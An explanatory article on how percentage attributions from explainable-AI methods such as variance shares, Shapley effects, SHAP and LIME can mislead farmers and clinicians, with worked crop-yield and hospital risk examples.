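# Do percentage contributions make AI predictions understandable to farmers and clinicians?

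## What does it mean to say that rainfall accounts for 40 per cent of a prediction?

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known. The facts are the model's inputs, or "features", and the estimate is its prediction. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind most recent models of this kind, a computer fits the formula to past cases with known outcomes. The formula may contain thousands or millions of fitted numbers. A farmer or doctor who read them would learn almost nothing about why one field or patient got a particular estimate, so researchers call such a model a "black box". Explainable AI refers to methods that describe such a model's behaviour in terms people can follow. Many of these are attribution methods, which divide a prediction, or the variation in predictions, among the inputs.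 Statements such as "rainfall accounts for 40 per cent" usually come from attribution methods.

In *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting*, Mello, Kumar and Nascimento (2026) predicted soybean yields in Brazil, in kilograms per hectare, from three kinds of input: the weather in a municipality during the growing season, the year of the crop, and a label for the region's soil and climate. Using twenty seasons of harvest records, they repeatedly held one season back and forecast it from the others. The national forecast was typically off by 149 kilograms per hectare, about 5 per cent, compared with 285 for a rule that averages the previous five harvests. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) describes a prototype web application with sliders for temperature, humidity, soil nutrients and acidity. The application returns yield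 forecasts from four models and a chart that breaks one forecast down by input.

In hospitals, the equivalent is a risk score. Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that warns staff when an inpatient may be about to get worse, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Houston Methodist's staff guide, *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), lists 16 inputs, including age, recent vital signs, laboratory results and the use of supplemental oxygen. The doctor sees a single score alongside the factors that contributed to it. Other scores estimate risk over a longer period. *Explainable AI to Guide the Design of Interpretable Prediction Models* (Yan and Tsaftaris, 2026) used the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or older in Lothian, Scotland, to estimate the risk of a fall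 or related injury within a year. Just under 4 per cent of them had one in that time.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a model forecasts a yield of 2,500 kilograms per hectare for a wheat field, its average forecast for the district is 3,000, and the user reads that rainfall accounts for 40 per cent of the prediction. That statement could mean at least four different things.

| What the sentence may mean | The question it answers |
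|---|---|
| Rainfall explains 40 per cent of the variation in yield across many fields or years. | Why do harvests differ from one another? |
| Rainfall makes up 40 per cent of the gap between this field's forecast and the average forecast. | Why did this field get a lower number than usual? |
| Rainfall holds 40 per cent of the model's total "importance" score. | Which inputs move the model's forecasts most, taken over all cases? |
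| Rain caused 40 per cent of the yield. | How much smaller would this harvest have been with less rain? |

The claim about variation describes a set of harvests and cannot be applied to a single one. Abera, Gayler and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal climatic signals in cereal yield variability and trends in Ethiopia*, used data from 1995 to 2018 to calculate how much of the year-to-year variation in cereal yields in each administrative zone was explained by changes in temperature, rain and sunlight. The part explained by one input is its variance share, which depends heavily on which harvests are compared. Ray, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Climate variation explains a third of global crop yield variability*, calculated from records for about 13,500 political units that climate explains a third of the variability in maize, rice, wheat and soybean yields worldwide. The figure exceeds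 60 per cent in large parts of the main grain regions, but in some areas they found no significant influence. A crop can depend on rain even when rain's share is low, because rain that falls in the same amount every year cannot explain why one harvest differs from the next.

The method measures contributions from a baseline prediction, which here is the district average of 3,000 kilograms. The forecast for this field is 500 kilograms lower. If the method assigns 200 of those kilograms to poor rainfall, then rainfall's contribution is minus 200 kilograms, or 40 per cent of the gap. It is also 8 per cent of the forecast, so a reader who sees only a percentage has to guess whether it is a share of the gap or of the forecast. SHAP, the most widely used method for calculating contributions, can give them in kilograms, which are easier to read. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained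 Settings?* (2026), a study of Sierra Leone, charts rainfall's contribution to each year's predicted rice yield this way, and finds that rain in May and June, around planting, affects the predictions most. Percentages can also exceed 100, because some contributions raise the forecast while others lower it. If poor rain had lowered the wheat forecast by 600 kilograms and good soil had raised it by 100, rainfall would account for 120 per cent of the gap.

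An importance score is the average size of an input's contribution across cases, ignoring whether each contribution raised or lowered the prediction. It can then be expressed as a share of the total for all inputs. Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* classes such scores as "global" methods, which describe a model as a whole, while "local" methods explain single predictions. In the Brazilian soybean model, the crop year scored 760 kilograms per hectare, the weather 197 and the region 94, so the year had nearly three-quarters of the total and the weather less than a fifth. The year's large score mostly reflects the growth in harvests over time, because Mello and colleagues computed the scores on two recent seasons, against the model's average prediction over its training data, and Brazilian yields had been climbing for twenty years. A farmer could easily conclude from these shares that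 weather hardly matters, even though the same analysis points to weather and region as the reasons yields rise and fall from season to season.

Specialists also confuse these claims. *AgroSense 2.0* (Pandey, Tewari and Laskar, 2026) presents a system that recommends which of 22 crops to plant. The paper averages the sizes of contributions, but then describes the two leading inputs, rainfall and soil acidity, as accounting for the "largest share of prediction variance", which is a different quantity. An average over all cases can also obscure large differences between crops. In the paper's scores, rainfall makes up about 72 per cent of the total for rice and about 2 per cent for cotton.

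In ordinary speech "accounts for" suggests a cause, and a causal claim is the hardest kind to justify. A crop yields nothing without water and nothing without light, so the whole harvest could be attributed to either. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), a philosophical paper about genes and environment, starts from the widely accepted view that in a single case it makes no sense to credit one of two entangled causes over the other, even if one is responsible for more of the variation across a population. A researcher can hope to estimate the effect of a stated change. Abera and colleagues cite earlier estimates that a lack of rain or dry spells at flowering and grain filling cut yields in northern Ethiopia by 40 per cent, and that growing-season rain 10 per cent below the long-term average lowered national food production by 4.4 per cent. That 40 per cent is a loss of yield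 under stated conditions, whereas the paper's own regressions measure how much of the variation in yields the weather explains, so neither figure can be substituted for the other.

Contributions and importance scores do not establish causation either. Mello and colleagues ask readers to interpret theirs as associations. In the Sierra Leone study, rainfall dominates the model's predictions, yet yields collapsed in 2018 without a matching shortage of rain and reached record levels from 2020 to 2022, when rainfall was below average. The study attributes the record years to policy programmes that increased the use of farm inputs.

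### Why developers want to show reasons

The argument for showing farmers such figures is that they may reject advice that comes without reasons. In *The role of explainability in AI for agriculture*, Girmay gives the example of an irrigation tool that recommends less water based on weather forecasts and soil-moisture sensors. If the farmer disagrees and the tool offers no explanation, Girmay argues, the farmer may well rely on experience and ignore the recommendation, or stop using the system altogether. Girmay defines explainability as communicating "how and to what extent" the underlying data influenced a decision. The "to what extent" part of this definition comes close to requiring percentages.

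Sruti Das Choudhury's project at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln tries to meet such a request. Her team gives a model about 50 facts about a field, such as soil acidity, rainfall and temperature range, and asks it which crop to plant. The explanation is supposed to show which facts influenced the answer most, and by how much. *Choudhury leading explainable AI project in agriculture* (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, 2025) reports that she expects this to build farmers' trust and wants to check the explanations against what farmers already know. Others express stronger hopes. Pandey and colleagues write that in tools for farmers "trust is predicated on explanation". A news item, *Explainable AI helps describe how weather conditions impact sunflower yield* (Science Societies, 2025), says current research aims for output that lets people "fully understand exactly how the algorithm came to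 a certain conclusion".

Yan and Tsaftaris make a similar argument about medicine, writing that simpler statistical models remain the standard because the opacity of complex models limits the trust clinicians need for decisions. They used SHAP contributions from a complex model to guide the design of a conventional one that people can inspect. This improved a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk only slightly, from 0.715 to 0.719. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, interviewed 15 physicians and nurses about prototype displays for a deterioration score. One physician, worried about black-box models that had led to inequity, wanted to know what went into the model and what it did with the information, and would otherwise probably dismiss it "out of hand". A nurse, thinking about how to discuss risk factors with patients, said that "most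 people understand in percentages". Another physician thought a ballpark figure was enough.

All this makes a reasonable case that people may not use advice that comes without an explanation, but a much weaker case that a list of percentages would solve the problem. Das Choudhury only states an expectation, and Girmay only makes an argument. The physician wanted to know what a model does with its information, which is more than a contribution chart shows. Checking a model against farmers' knowledge is also limited, because a model can give weight to every input an experienced farmer would name and still forecast badly. A paper can also misreport an explanation. The abstract of *AgroSense 2.0* names potassium and temperature as the primary drivers of its coffee recommendations, but a table in the same paper scores both at 0.00 for coffee and ranks humidity and nitrogen highest.

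### Clarity, understanding, trust and reliance

An explanation can have four separate outcomes for the person who receives it, and it can produce any of them without the rest. Das Choudhury hopes for a model that is "more transparent, interpretable and trustworthy", which is easy to read as a single achievement.

Clarity, meaning that the reader finds the explanation easy to follow, is the mildest standard. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model turned a SHAP chart for Japanese rice yields into recommendations for farmers and then revised them ten times. One of the seven rating criteria was clarity, which included whether farmers could "grasp the main points without confusion". The average score across all seven rose by 30 to 33 per cent, peaked at the third and fourth revisions,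 and dropped as the text grew wordy. But no farmer had to use the advice. The raters were 12 crop scientists and 14 language models, whose scores are a guess at what farmers would find clear.

To test whether readers understand a model's prediction, we can ask them how it would change if an input were different, because that question has a right answer. Readers shown a percentage must also know which of the four claims it expresses. One physician told Butler and colleagues that if age were 95 per cent of a risk score there would be nothing to change, whereas if it was "really just their blood pressure" the job was to get the patient through the shock. The physician quickly and confidently took an input's share of the score as a guide to what treatment can fix, but a contribution chart alone does not support that inference.

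To trust a model is to expect its advice to be good enough to act on. People can do this without understanding the model at all, as most people trust a weather forecast, and sometimes understanding it better should make them trust it less. An earlier version of the Punjab yield models scored almost perfectly when tested on a random fifth of a table with only 414 rows, and *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* warns against taking that result at face value. A farmer who learned this would be right to trust the forecast less.

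Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so researchers can measure it only on cases where they know the true answer. Suppose Girmay's irrigation tool recommends less water because a broken sensor registers dry soil as wet. The chart correctly shows soil moisture as the largest contribution to the recommendation. A farmer may find the chart clear, read it correctly, trust the tool more because of it, and lose part of the crop by following the wrong advice. This is called overreliance. A neighbour with the same chart might check the soil, find it dry and leave the water on.

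## How is a variance share calculated, and what can change it?

Variance measures how widely numbers are spread around their average. For a field's harvests, it is the average of the squared distances between each year's harvest and the average harvest. Harvests of 2, 3 and 4 tonnes have an average of 3 and squared distances of 1, 0 and 1, so their variance is about 0.67. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is about 0.8 tonnes and is easier to picture because it is in tonnes. Statisticians divide up the variance instead because the variances of unrelated quantities add up, while standard deviations do not. If rain and pests vary independently and each simply adds or removes some yield, the variance due to rain plus the variance due to pests equals the variance of the yield.

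To find rainfall's share, sort the fields into groups with the same rainfall and calculate each group's average yield. If rainfall matters on its own, these averages differ. Their variance, divided by the variance of all the yields, is rainfall's first-order share:

first-order share = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the yield, X is the rainfall, and E[Y|X] is the average yield among fields with a given rainfall. Specialists call this share a Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that an input's Sobol index can be interpreted as the part of the variance due to that input alone, as long as the inputs are independent, meaning that knowing one does not help in guessing another.

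### The same crop in two regions

In a simple example, a crop's yield equals 2 × water + nitrogen. Water and nitrogen vary independently from field to field, each with a variance of 1. Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so water accounts for 4 units of the yield's variance and nitrogen for 1. The total is 5, so water's share is 80 per cent and nitrogen's is 20 per cent.

In a neighbouring region farmers irrigate, so the water supply varies much less between fields, with a variance of 0.1. Water now accounts for 0.4 of the 1.4 units of variance in yield, so its share falls to 29 per cent and nitrogen's rises to 71 per cent, even though an extra unit of water still adds two units of yield, twice as much as an extra unit of nitrogen.

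Irrigation seems to have a similar effect on real harvests. Ray and colleagues found no statistically significant influence of climate on rice yields in some heavily irrigated parts of West Bengal and Orissa, India. Heino, Kinnunen and colleagues (2023), in *Increased probability of hot and dry weather extremes during the growing season*, found that weather explained less of the variation in wheat yields where irrigation is common, as in northern India and Pakistan.

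### Inputs that interact or overlap

First-order shares miss effects that inputs have only in combination. Suppose farmers sow half their fields early and half late, and the rains come early in half the years and late in the other half. Yield is one unit above average when sowing and rain match, and one unit below when they do not. Early-sown and late-sown fields each do well in half the years, so their average yields are equal and the first-order share of sowing date is zero. The share of rain timing is zero for the same reason, even though the two inputs together determine the yield completely.

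The total share includes such interactions. It measures how much of the variance would remain, on average, for someone who knew every input except the one in question:

total share = E[Var(Y|all other inputs)] / Var(Y)

Someone who knows only the sowing date knows nothing about the yield, so rain has a total share of 100 per cent. Sowing date also has a total share of 100 per cent, and the two add up to 200 because both include the same interaction. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023), which applies these methods to estimates of the radiation dose to organs in a CT scan, shows the variance as overlapping circles. An input's whole circle is its total share, and the part that no other circle covers is its first-order share. In the sowing example the two circles coincide, so both first-order shares are zero.

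Most readers expect percentages to add up to 100. The statistician Art Owen proposed a way to divide the variance into shares that always do, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. His method starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each raises the explained part of the variance. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each input, which are called Shapley effects. In the sowing example, whichever input comes first explains nothing and the second explains everything, so each gets 50 per cent. SHAP uses the same averaging over orders to divide a single prediction.

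Inputs in farming are rarely independent. Hot summers, for example, tend to be dry. When inputs are dependent, a Sobol index is no longer a percentage of variance explained, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) points out that the first-order shares can then add up to more than the whole variance.

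In an extreme case, a field has two soil-moisture sensors that always give the same reading, and the model uses only one of them. Either reading determines the forecast, so both sensors have a first-order share of 100 per cent. Neither reading adds information once the other is known, so both total shares are zero. The Shapley division gives all the credit to whichever sensor comes first and averages over the two possible orders. The unused sensor therefore gets 50 per cent, even though removing it would not change any forecast.

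| Example | First-order shares | Total shares | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water and nitrogen, without irrigation | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Sowing date and timing of rain | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% |
| Sensor in use and its duplicate | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 50% and 50% |

The three methods agree when the model is additive and the inputs are independent. The other two examples have identical Shapley effects, even though both inputs are essential in one example and the model uses only one input in the other.

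This can also happen when the sensors don't match perfectly. Iooss and Prieur show that if a model passes on one of two normally distributed readings, the unused reading gets a Shapley effect of half the squared correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, that is 32 per cent. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this result "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. They propose weighting the possible orders unequally, so that an input the model does not use gets zero. Their method excludes exact duplicates, where no one could tell from the readings and forecasts alone which sensor the model uses.

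Herin and colleagues do not think it is always wrong to give a share to an input that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. That share can help someone rank the sources of variation, but it misleads someone who wants to know which inputs the model ignores. They suggest calculating both divisions of the variance.

### Variation in forecasts and variation in harvests

The shares described so far divide the variance of a model's output. The inputs determine that output completely, so the Shapley effects add up to 100 per cent even if the model forecasts badly. Studies of real harvests usually start from a regression, an equation fitted to past outcomes, and report its R², the fraction of the variance in those outcomes that the equation reproduces. To measure the "relative importance" of the inputs, researchers then divide up the R². A common method is the LMG measure, named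 after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, which averages each input's addition to R² over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. The LMG shares add up to R², and the rest of the variance is not assigned to any input. Herin and colleagues treat LMG as the regression counterpart of Shapley effects.

The two kinds of share can differ widely for the same model. Suppose the forecasts from the water and nitrogen rule have a variance of 5 and the harvests have a variance of 10. Suppose also that the forecast errors are unrelated to the forecasts. Water then accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in forecasts and 40 per cent of the variation in harvests. Nitrogen accounts for 20 and 10 per cent, and half the variation in harvests remains unexplained.

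The unexplained half can contain chance, measurement error, unrecorded causes, and effects of water and nitrogen that the equation misrepresents. *Climate change in Bangladesh* reports a regression that explains 33 per cent of the variability in yields of Aus, one of the country's three rice crops, and attributes the other 67 per cent to "non-climatic factors". But the only climate inputs were maximum temperature, minimum temperature and rainfall, so the 67 per cent also includes any effect of sunshine or of a badly timed dry spell.

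A model's own shares can mislead for the same reason. In *Interpretability of deep learning models for crop yield forecasting*, Paudel, de Wit and colleagues (2023) asked crop experts to examine importance scores from neural networks that forecast wheat and maize yields in France. The best of the networks captured the long-term trend and lasting features of the land well, but captured the effects of extreme temperatures and moisture poorly. If a model like this gives heat a small share, the model may be underestimating the effect of heat, and the crop may still be vulnerable to it.

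R² can also be too high. An equation fitted to past harvests will match some of them by luck, and each extra input makes this more likely. With thirty years of data, four inputs unrelated to yield will on average appear to explain about 14 per cent of its variation. The usual correction for this lowers the figure for Boro, the Bangladeshi winter rice crop, from 16 per cent to 10. A stricter check is to test the equation on years that were not used to fit it.

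### Lewontin's objection

The best-known argument against treating variance shares as a guide to causes comes from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) criticised how researchers used heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. In a commentary published with the reprint, Steven Rose recalls that the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued in 1969 that IQ was about 80 per cent heritable, and that environment therefore could not account for the gap in average scores between black and white Americans.

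Lewontin replied that heritability does not indicate how much a change of environment could alter a trait. A trait with a heritability of 100 per cent can still change completely after a simple environmental change. Otherwise, he wrote, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. The share also depends on who is in the population. The genetic share of a trait may be small because genes barely affect it, or because nearly everyone carries the same relevant genes, and the analysis cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, water's share was small in the irrigated region because water varied little there.

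A genetic share also doesn't show how the genes have their effect. Lewontin described a causal chain from genes to skin colour, to discrimination in hiring, to lower income. An analysis of variance would count this as heritability of "economic success", even though the chain would break if employers stopped discriminating.

In Lewontin's view, researchers need the norm of reaction, a table showing the trait that results from each combination of genes and environment. He plotted one from older experiments on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures. Many of the strains' lines crossed, so the ranking of the strains depended on the temperature. When strains react so differently, removing one source of variation can increase total variation. For example, if all the farmers in a region switched to the more weather-sensitive of two wheat varieties, the genetic differences between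 their fields would disappear, but their harvests could vary more than before.

Lewontin made an exception for cases where the effects of genes and environment simply add up. He argued that the analysis of variance can then recover the real relationship, whatever mix of genes and environments the population has. In the water and nitrogen example, the rule is additive and a unit of water has the same effect in both regions, so a researcher in either region could estimate that effect correctly. But water's share of the variance still drops from 80 per cent in one region to 29 per cent in the other. Additivity therefore lets researchers apply the estimated effect of a unit to another population, but not the percentage.

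Later writers have mostly argued about what remains useful. Northcott, in the philosophical paper on genes and environment mentioned earlier, extends Lewontin's critique and calls the analysis of variance ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own farming examples for not clearly separating effects from measurable factors. A trial may show that yields differ between varieties and locations, but finding out which genes or soil properties are responsible takes further research.

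The defensible uses of variance shares are those that answer questions about variation. Lewontin accepted that the shares can help predict how fast selection will change a population, provided the analysis separates out the additive part of the genetic variance. He thought this of little practical interest for humans, but plant breeders need it. If the additive part is 40 per cent of the variance in height, and a breeder picks parents that are 10 centimetres taller than average, the next generation should be about 4 centimetres taller in similar growing conditions. Engineers use Sobol indices for similar purposes. Iooss and Prieur list several, including finding the inputs whose uncertainty is most worth reducing and those that can be fixed at one value without affecting the result. Lewontin's objection doesn't apply to these uses, because the breeder and the engineer apply the share to the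 conditions that produced it. If conditions change, however, the share can change too. Freese (2006), commenting on Lewontin's paper, observes that medical advances can lower the heritability of health outcomes by treating their biological causes, and can also raise it if inherited psychological traits affect who benefits fully from treatment.

### Does climate explain a third of crop yields?

Ray and colleagues attributed a third of yield variability to climate, and their figure is one of the most widely repeated variance shares in farming. It covers only year-to-year variation within each political unit, such as a county or district. The researchers took each unit's yields from 1979 to 2008 and removed the long-term trend, and with it the steady gains from better seed and fertiliser. Because they analysed each unit separately, lasting differences between good and poor land didn't count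 either. They compared 27 equations linking the remaining variation to temperature and rainfall, kept the one that fitted best after a penalty for extra terms, and tested whether it did better than no climate information. The climate share was that equation's R².

*Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (2026) reports that most of the variation in yields comes from persistent differences between regions rather than year-to-year changes. A model can therefore explain much of the overall variation by recognising which regions are productive. Trends also affect the share. In the Brazilian soybean study, Mello and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.629 between forecasts and harvests over twenty years within a municipality. Squaring that correlation gives about 40 per cent of the variance, but the yields had not been adjusted for their long-term rise, so not all of that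 share can be attributed to weather.

The "global" average leaves out much of the farmland. Ray and colleagues averaged only over areas where the equation passed their significance test, which were about 53 per cent of the harvested area for rice, 70 per cent for maize and 79 per cent for wheat. Counting the rest as zero would lower the figure for maize from 39 to about 27 per cent and the figure for rice from 32 to 17 per cent. That would be too harsh, since a failed significance test does not prove that climate has no influence, but the average depends heavily on how these areas are treated. The share also varies widely by place: climate explained about 79 per cent of the variability in rice yields in the parts of Japan that passed the test, but often between 0 and 15 per cent in Indonesia. Some of the unexplained variation is also due to weather, because the study did not include sunshine,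 wind or the timing of heat and dry spells.

Two later studies, both co-authored by Ray, used machine learning and tested their models on data that had not been used to fit them. *The effects of climate extremes on global agricultural yields* (Vogel, Donat and colleagues, 2019) analysed harvests from 1961 to 2008, and Heino and colleagues analysed harvests from 1980 to 2009.

| Crop | Ray and colleagues | Vogel and colleagues | Heino and colleagues (95% interval) |
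|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 39% | 49% | 50% (38–62%) |
| Wheat | 35% | 46% (spring wheat only) | 25% (14–35%) |
| Rice | 32% | 28% | 11% (1–23%) |
| Soybean | between 32% and 39% | 20% | 21% (9–33%) |

The newer estimates suggest that weather plays a substantial role in maize yields, but a much smaller one in soybean and rice than "a third" implies. They are not a straightforward correction, however, because the choice of method also affects the share. Both studies combined yields from around the world before calculating the global share. This tends to raise the share because local ups and downs largely cancel out, while testing on unseen data tends to lower it.

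The share is also likely to change over time. Proctor, Vargas Zeppetello and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change increases the interannual variance of summer crop yields globally*, found that changes in temperature and water supply are making harvests more erratic. Seed World's *Why Climate Change is Making Rollercoaster Harvests the New Normal* reports that year-to-year variability increases by 7 per cent for maize, 10 per cent for sorghum and 19 per cent for soybean with each degree of warming. If the weather varies more and everything else stays the same, its share of the variance goes up, even if the plants are no more sensitive to it.

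People who repeat the claim tend to drop these conditions. *Addressing global hotspots of drought-related crop production losses* cites it as "more than a third". UGA Extension's *Climate's big impact on total crop yield* (2015), a post from a university service for farmers, first says the study shows how much of the yields themselves depends on climate, then correctly gives the figure as a share of variability. The original paper also misapplies the number. It multiplies the 39 per cent for maize by a typical yearly swing of 0.6 tonnes per hectare and by 94 million hectares to get a climate-driven fluctuation of 22 million tonnes. But the swing is a standard deviation, and the 39 per cent is a share of variance. The matching share of the standard deviation is the square root of 0.39, or 62 per cent, which would give about 35 million tonnes.

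A single farmer can learn only a little from a variance share. In a county with a high share, good and bad years have tended to follow the weather, which can help a farmer decide how much to save or whether to buy insurance tied to rainfall. But the farmer's own field may behave differently, because Ray and colleagues had no data below the level of the political unit. The share also does not measure how much a given change in the weather would affect yields. In Ethiopia, Abera and colleagues found that climate explained 44 per cent of the year-to-year variability in maize yields, yet an extra degree of warmth was associated with an average loss of only 0.25 per cent. And if weather accounts for a third of the variance and is unrelated to everything else that affects yields, perfectly steady weather would shrink the typical swing in yield by only about 18 per cent.

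## How is a single prediction divided among its inputs?

To explain this year's forecast for one field or one patient's risk score, developers usually use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), because a variance share cannot explain a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

As with Shapley effects, each input's share is its average effect over all possible orders of adding the inputs, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. In SHAP, the inputs correspond to the employees and the prediction to the profit.

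The analogy is imperfect because an employee can stay at home, but most models cannot run with a blood-pressure reading missing. Each "absent" input therefore needs a substitute, and the simplest is a fixed reference value, such as a normal blood pressure.

### A patient with high lactate and low blood pressure

A hospital model might estimate a patient's risk of getting worse from blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. In this example, the patient has high lactate and low blood pressure, and the reference values are normal readings for both inputs.

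| Readings taken from the patient | Readings set to normal | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both | 10% |
| Lactate | Blood pressure | 20% |
| Blood pressure | Lactate | 15% |
| Both | Neither | 45% |

The baseline is 10 per cent and the patient's prediction is 45 per cent, which leaves 35 percentage points to divide between lactate and blood pressure. Lactate raises the risk from 10 to 20 per cent if it comes first, which is 10 points, and from 15 to 45 per cent if it comes after blood pressure, which is 30 points. Its contribution is the average, 20 points. Blood pressure adds 5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after lactate, so its contribution is 15 points.

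The contributions add up to 35 points, the gap between the prediction and the baseline. They always add up to the gap because the steps lead from the baseline to the prediction, whatever their order. A display may instead show the contributions as percentages of the gap, with 57 per cent for lactate and 43 per cent for blood pressure.

If the two effects added up, the patient's risk would be 25 per cent. The other 20 points come from an interaction, which means they appear only when both readings are abnormal. SHAP gives half of them to each input, so lactate's 20 points consist of 10 of its own and 10 from the interaction. The SHAP software can list these parts separately for models built from decision trees, but an ordinary contribution chart shows only the totals. Partly because of interactions, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation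 Algorithms to the Real World*, want such charts to come with instructions for reading them.

### The general formula

With more inputs the calculation is the same, but there are more orders to average over. For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not include i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in the prediction when i joins the set. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, as in the hospital example. With three, the fraction is one third if S is empty or contains both of the other inputs, and one sixth if it contains only one of them.

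The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. The Epic Deterioration Index has 16 inputs, which can form 65,536 different sets and be arranged in about 21 trillion orders. Software therefore usually estimates the average from a sample of combinations, although a fast exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

The main theoretical argument for this formula is that Shapley proved it is the only one with these four properties. The contributions add up to the total. Inputs that have the same effect in every combination get equal contributions. An input that never changes v gets zero. If v is the sum of two functions, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two.

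In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that this theorem proves less than its users suppose, because it takes v as given. A model does not come with a v, so someone has to decide what the prediction would be when some inputs are unknown, and different decisions lead to very different contributions. In their view, this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason for preferring one version of SHAP over another.

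### LIME, the other common method

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a year before SHAP. LIME creates many altered versions of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple additive formula to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, with sneezing and a headache counting in favour of that prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

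For the four hospital predictions, the method might give the patient's own readings full weight, each version with one reading changed half weight, and the version with both changed a quarter. The best-fitting formula then gives lactate about 23 points and blood pressure about 18. Together they exceed the 35-point gap because the fitting doesn't require them to match it. Different weights would give different numbers. Lundberg and Lee showed that one set of weights makes this kind of fitting produce the Shapley values exactly, and a common version of SHAP uses those weights.

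LIME's formula may also fit badly if the model behaves in a complicated way close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can measure the fit and show it to the user. SHAP and LIME are two of many attribution methods, and the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. In that comparison, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

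### Turning signed contributions into percentages

In the hospital example, both contributions raise the risk, so converting them to percentages does little harm. The conversion does more harm when some contributions are negative. For example, a model has a baseline of 5.0 tonnes per hectare. For one field, good rain contributes +1.0 and a nitrogen shortage contributes −0.8, so the forecast is 5.2. Rain's percentage depends on which number the software divides by.

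| Divided by | Rain | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the sizes, ignoring signs (1.8 t/ha) | 56% | 44% |
| Net change from the baseline (0.2 t/ha) | 500% | −400% |
| Forecast (5.2 t/ha) | 19% | −15% |

Dividing the size of each contribution by the sum of the sizes gives percentages that add up to 100, but it hides whether each input raised or lowered the forecast. A farmer who reads "rain 56 per cent, nitrogen 44 per cent" could easily think that both helped. The percentages would be the same if both inputs had raised the forecast, to 6.8 tonnes, or if both had lowered it, to 3.2 tonnes.

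Dividing by the net change keeps the signs, but the percentages are unstable. If nitrogen's contribution were −0.9 instead of −0.8, rain's share would double to 1,000 per cent, although rain's contribution would still be one tonne. At −1.0, the net change would be zero and the percentage would be undefined.

Medical examples have the same problem. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains one patient's heart-disease prediction. The type of chest pain lowers the predicted risk by 15 percentage points, and a feature of the patient's heart tracing raises it by 14. With the smaller contributions included, the predicted risk is 19 points below the baseline of 53 per cent. The paper describes this as a risk about 36 per cent lower than the average patient's, which is also correct, because 19 is about 36 per cent of 53. A reader could also calculate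 that chest pain accounts for 78 per cent of the net reduction and the heart tracing for minus 73 per cent. The contributions in percentage points are much easier to follow than any of these percentages.

### Which cases form the baseline?

Every contribution is a comparison with a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the contribution's size or sign. Suppose a model's predicted yield rises by half a tonne per hectare for each extra 100 millimetres of rain, and a field received 400 millimetres. Rain contributes +0.5 tonnes per hectare if the baseline is the district average of 300 millimetres, but −0.5 if it is the farm's own average of 500. Both values are correct, because the field received more rain than the district average and less than the farm's.

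In the hospital example, suppose the reference patient has low blood pressure and normal lactate, which might make sense on a ward where most patients have low blood pressure. The baseline is now 15 per cent and the gap is 30 points. The patient's blood pressure no longer differs from the reference, so it contributes nothing, and lactate's share rises from 57 to 100 per cent. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with a model that multiplies two inputs, and conclude that both divisions are valid but answer different questions.

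Some baselines are not sensible comparisons. Software sometimes sets absent inputs to zero, but no living patient has a blood pressure of zero. Chen and colleagues show that zero can also be arbitrary, using a simple additive model with height, weight and gender as inputs. A man's gender contributes zero to his prediction under one numerical coding of gender and −10 when the codes are swapped, although the model gives him the same prediction.

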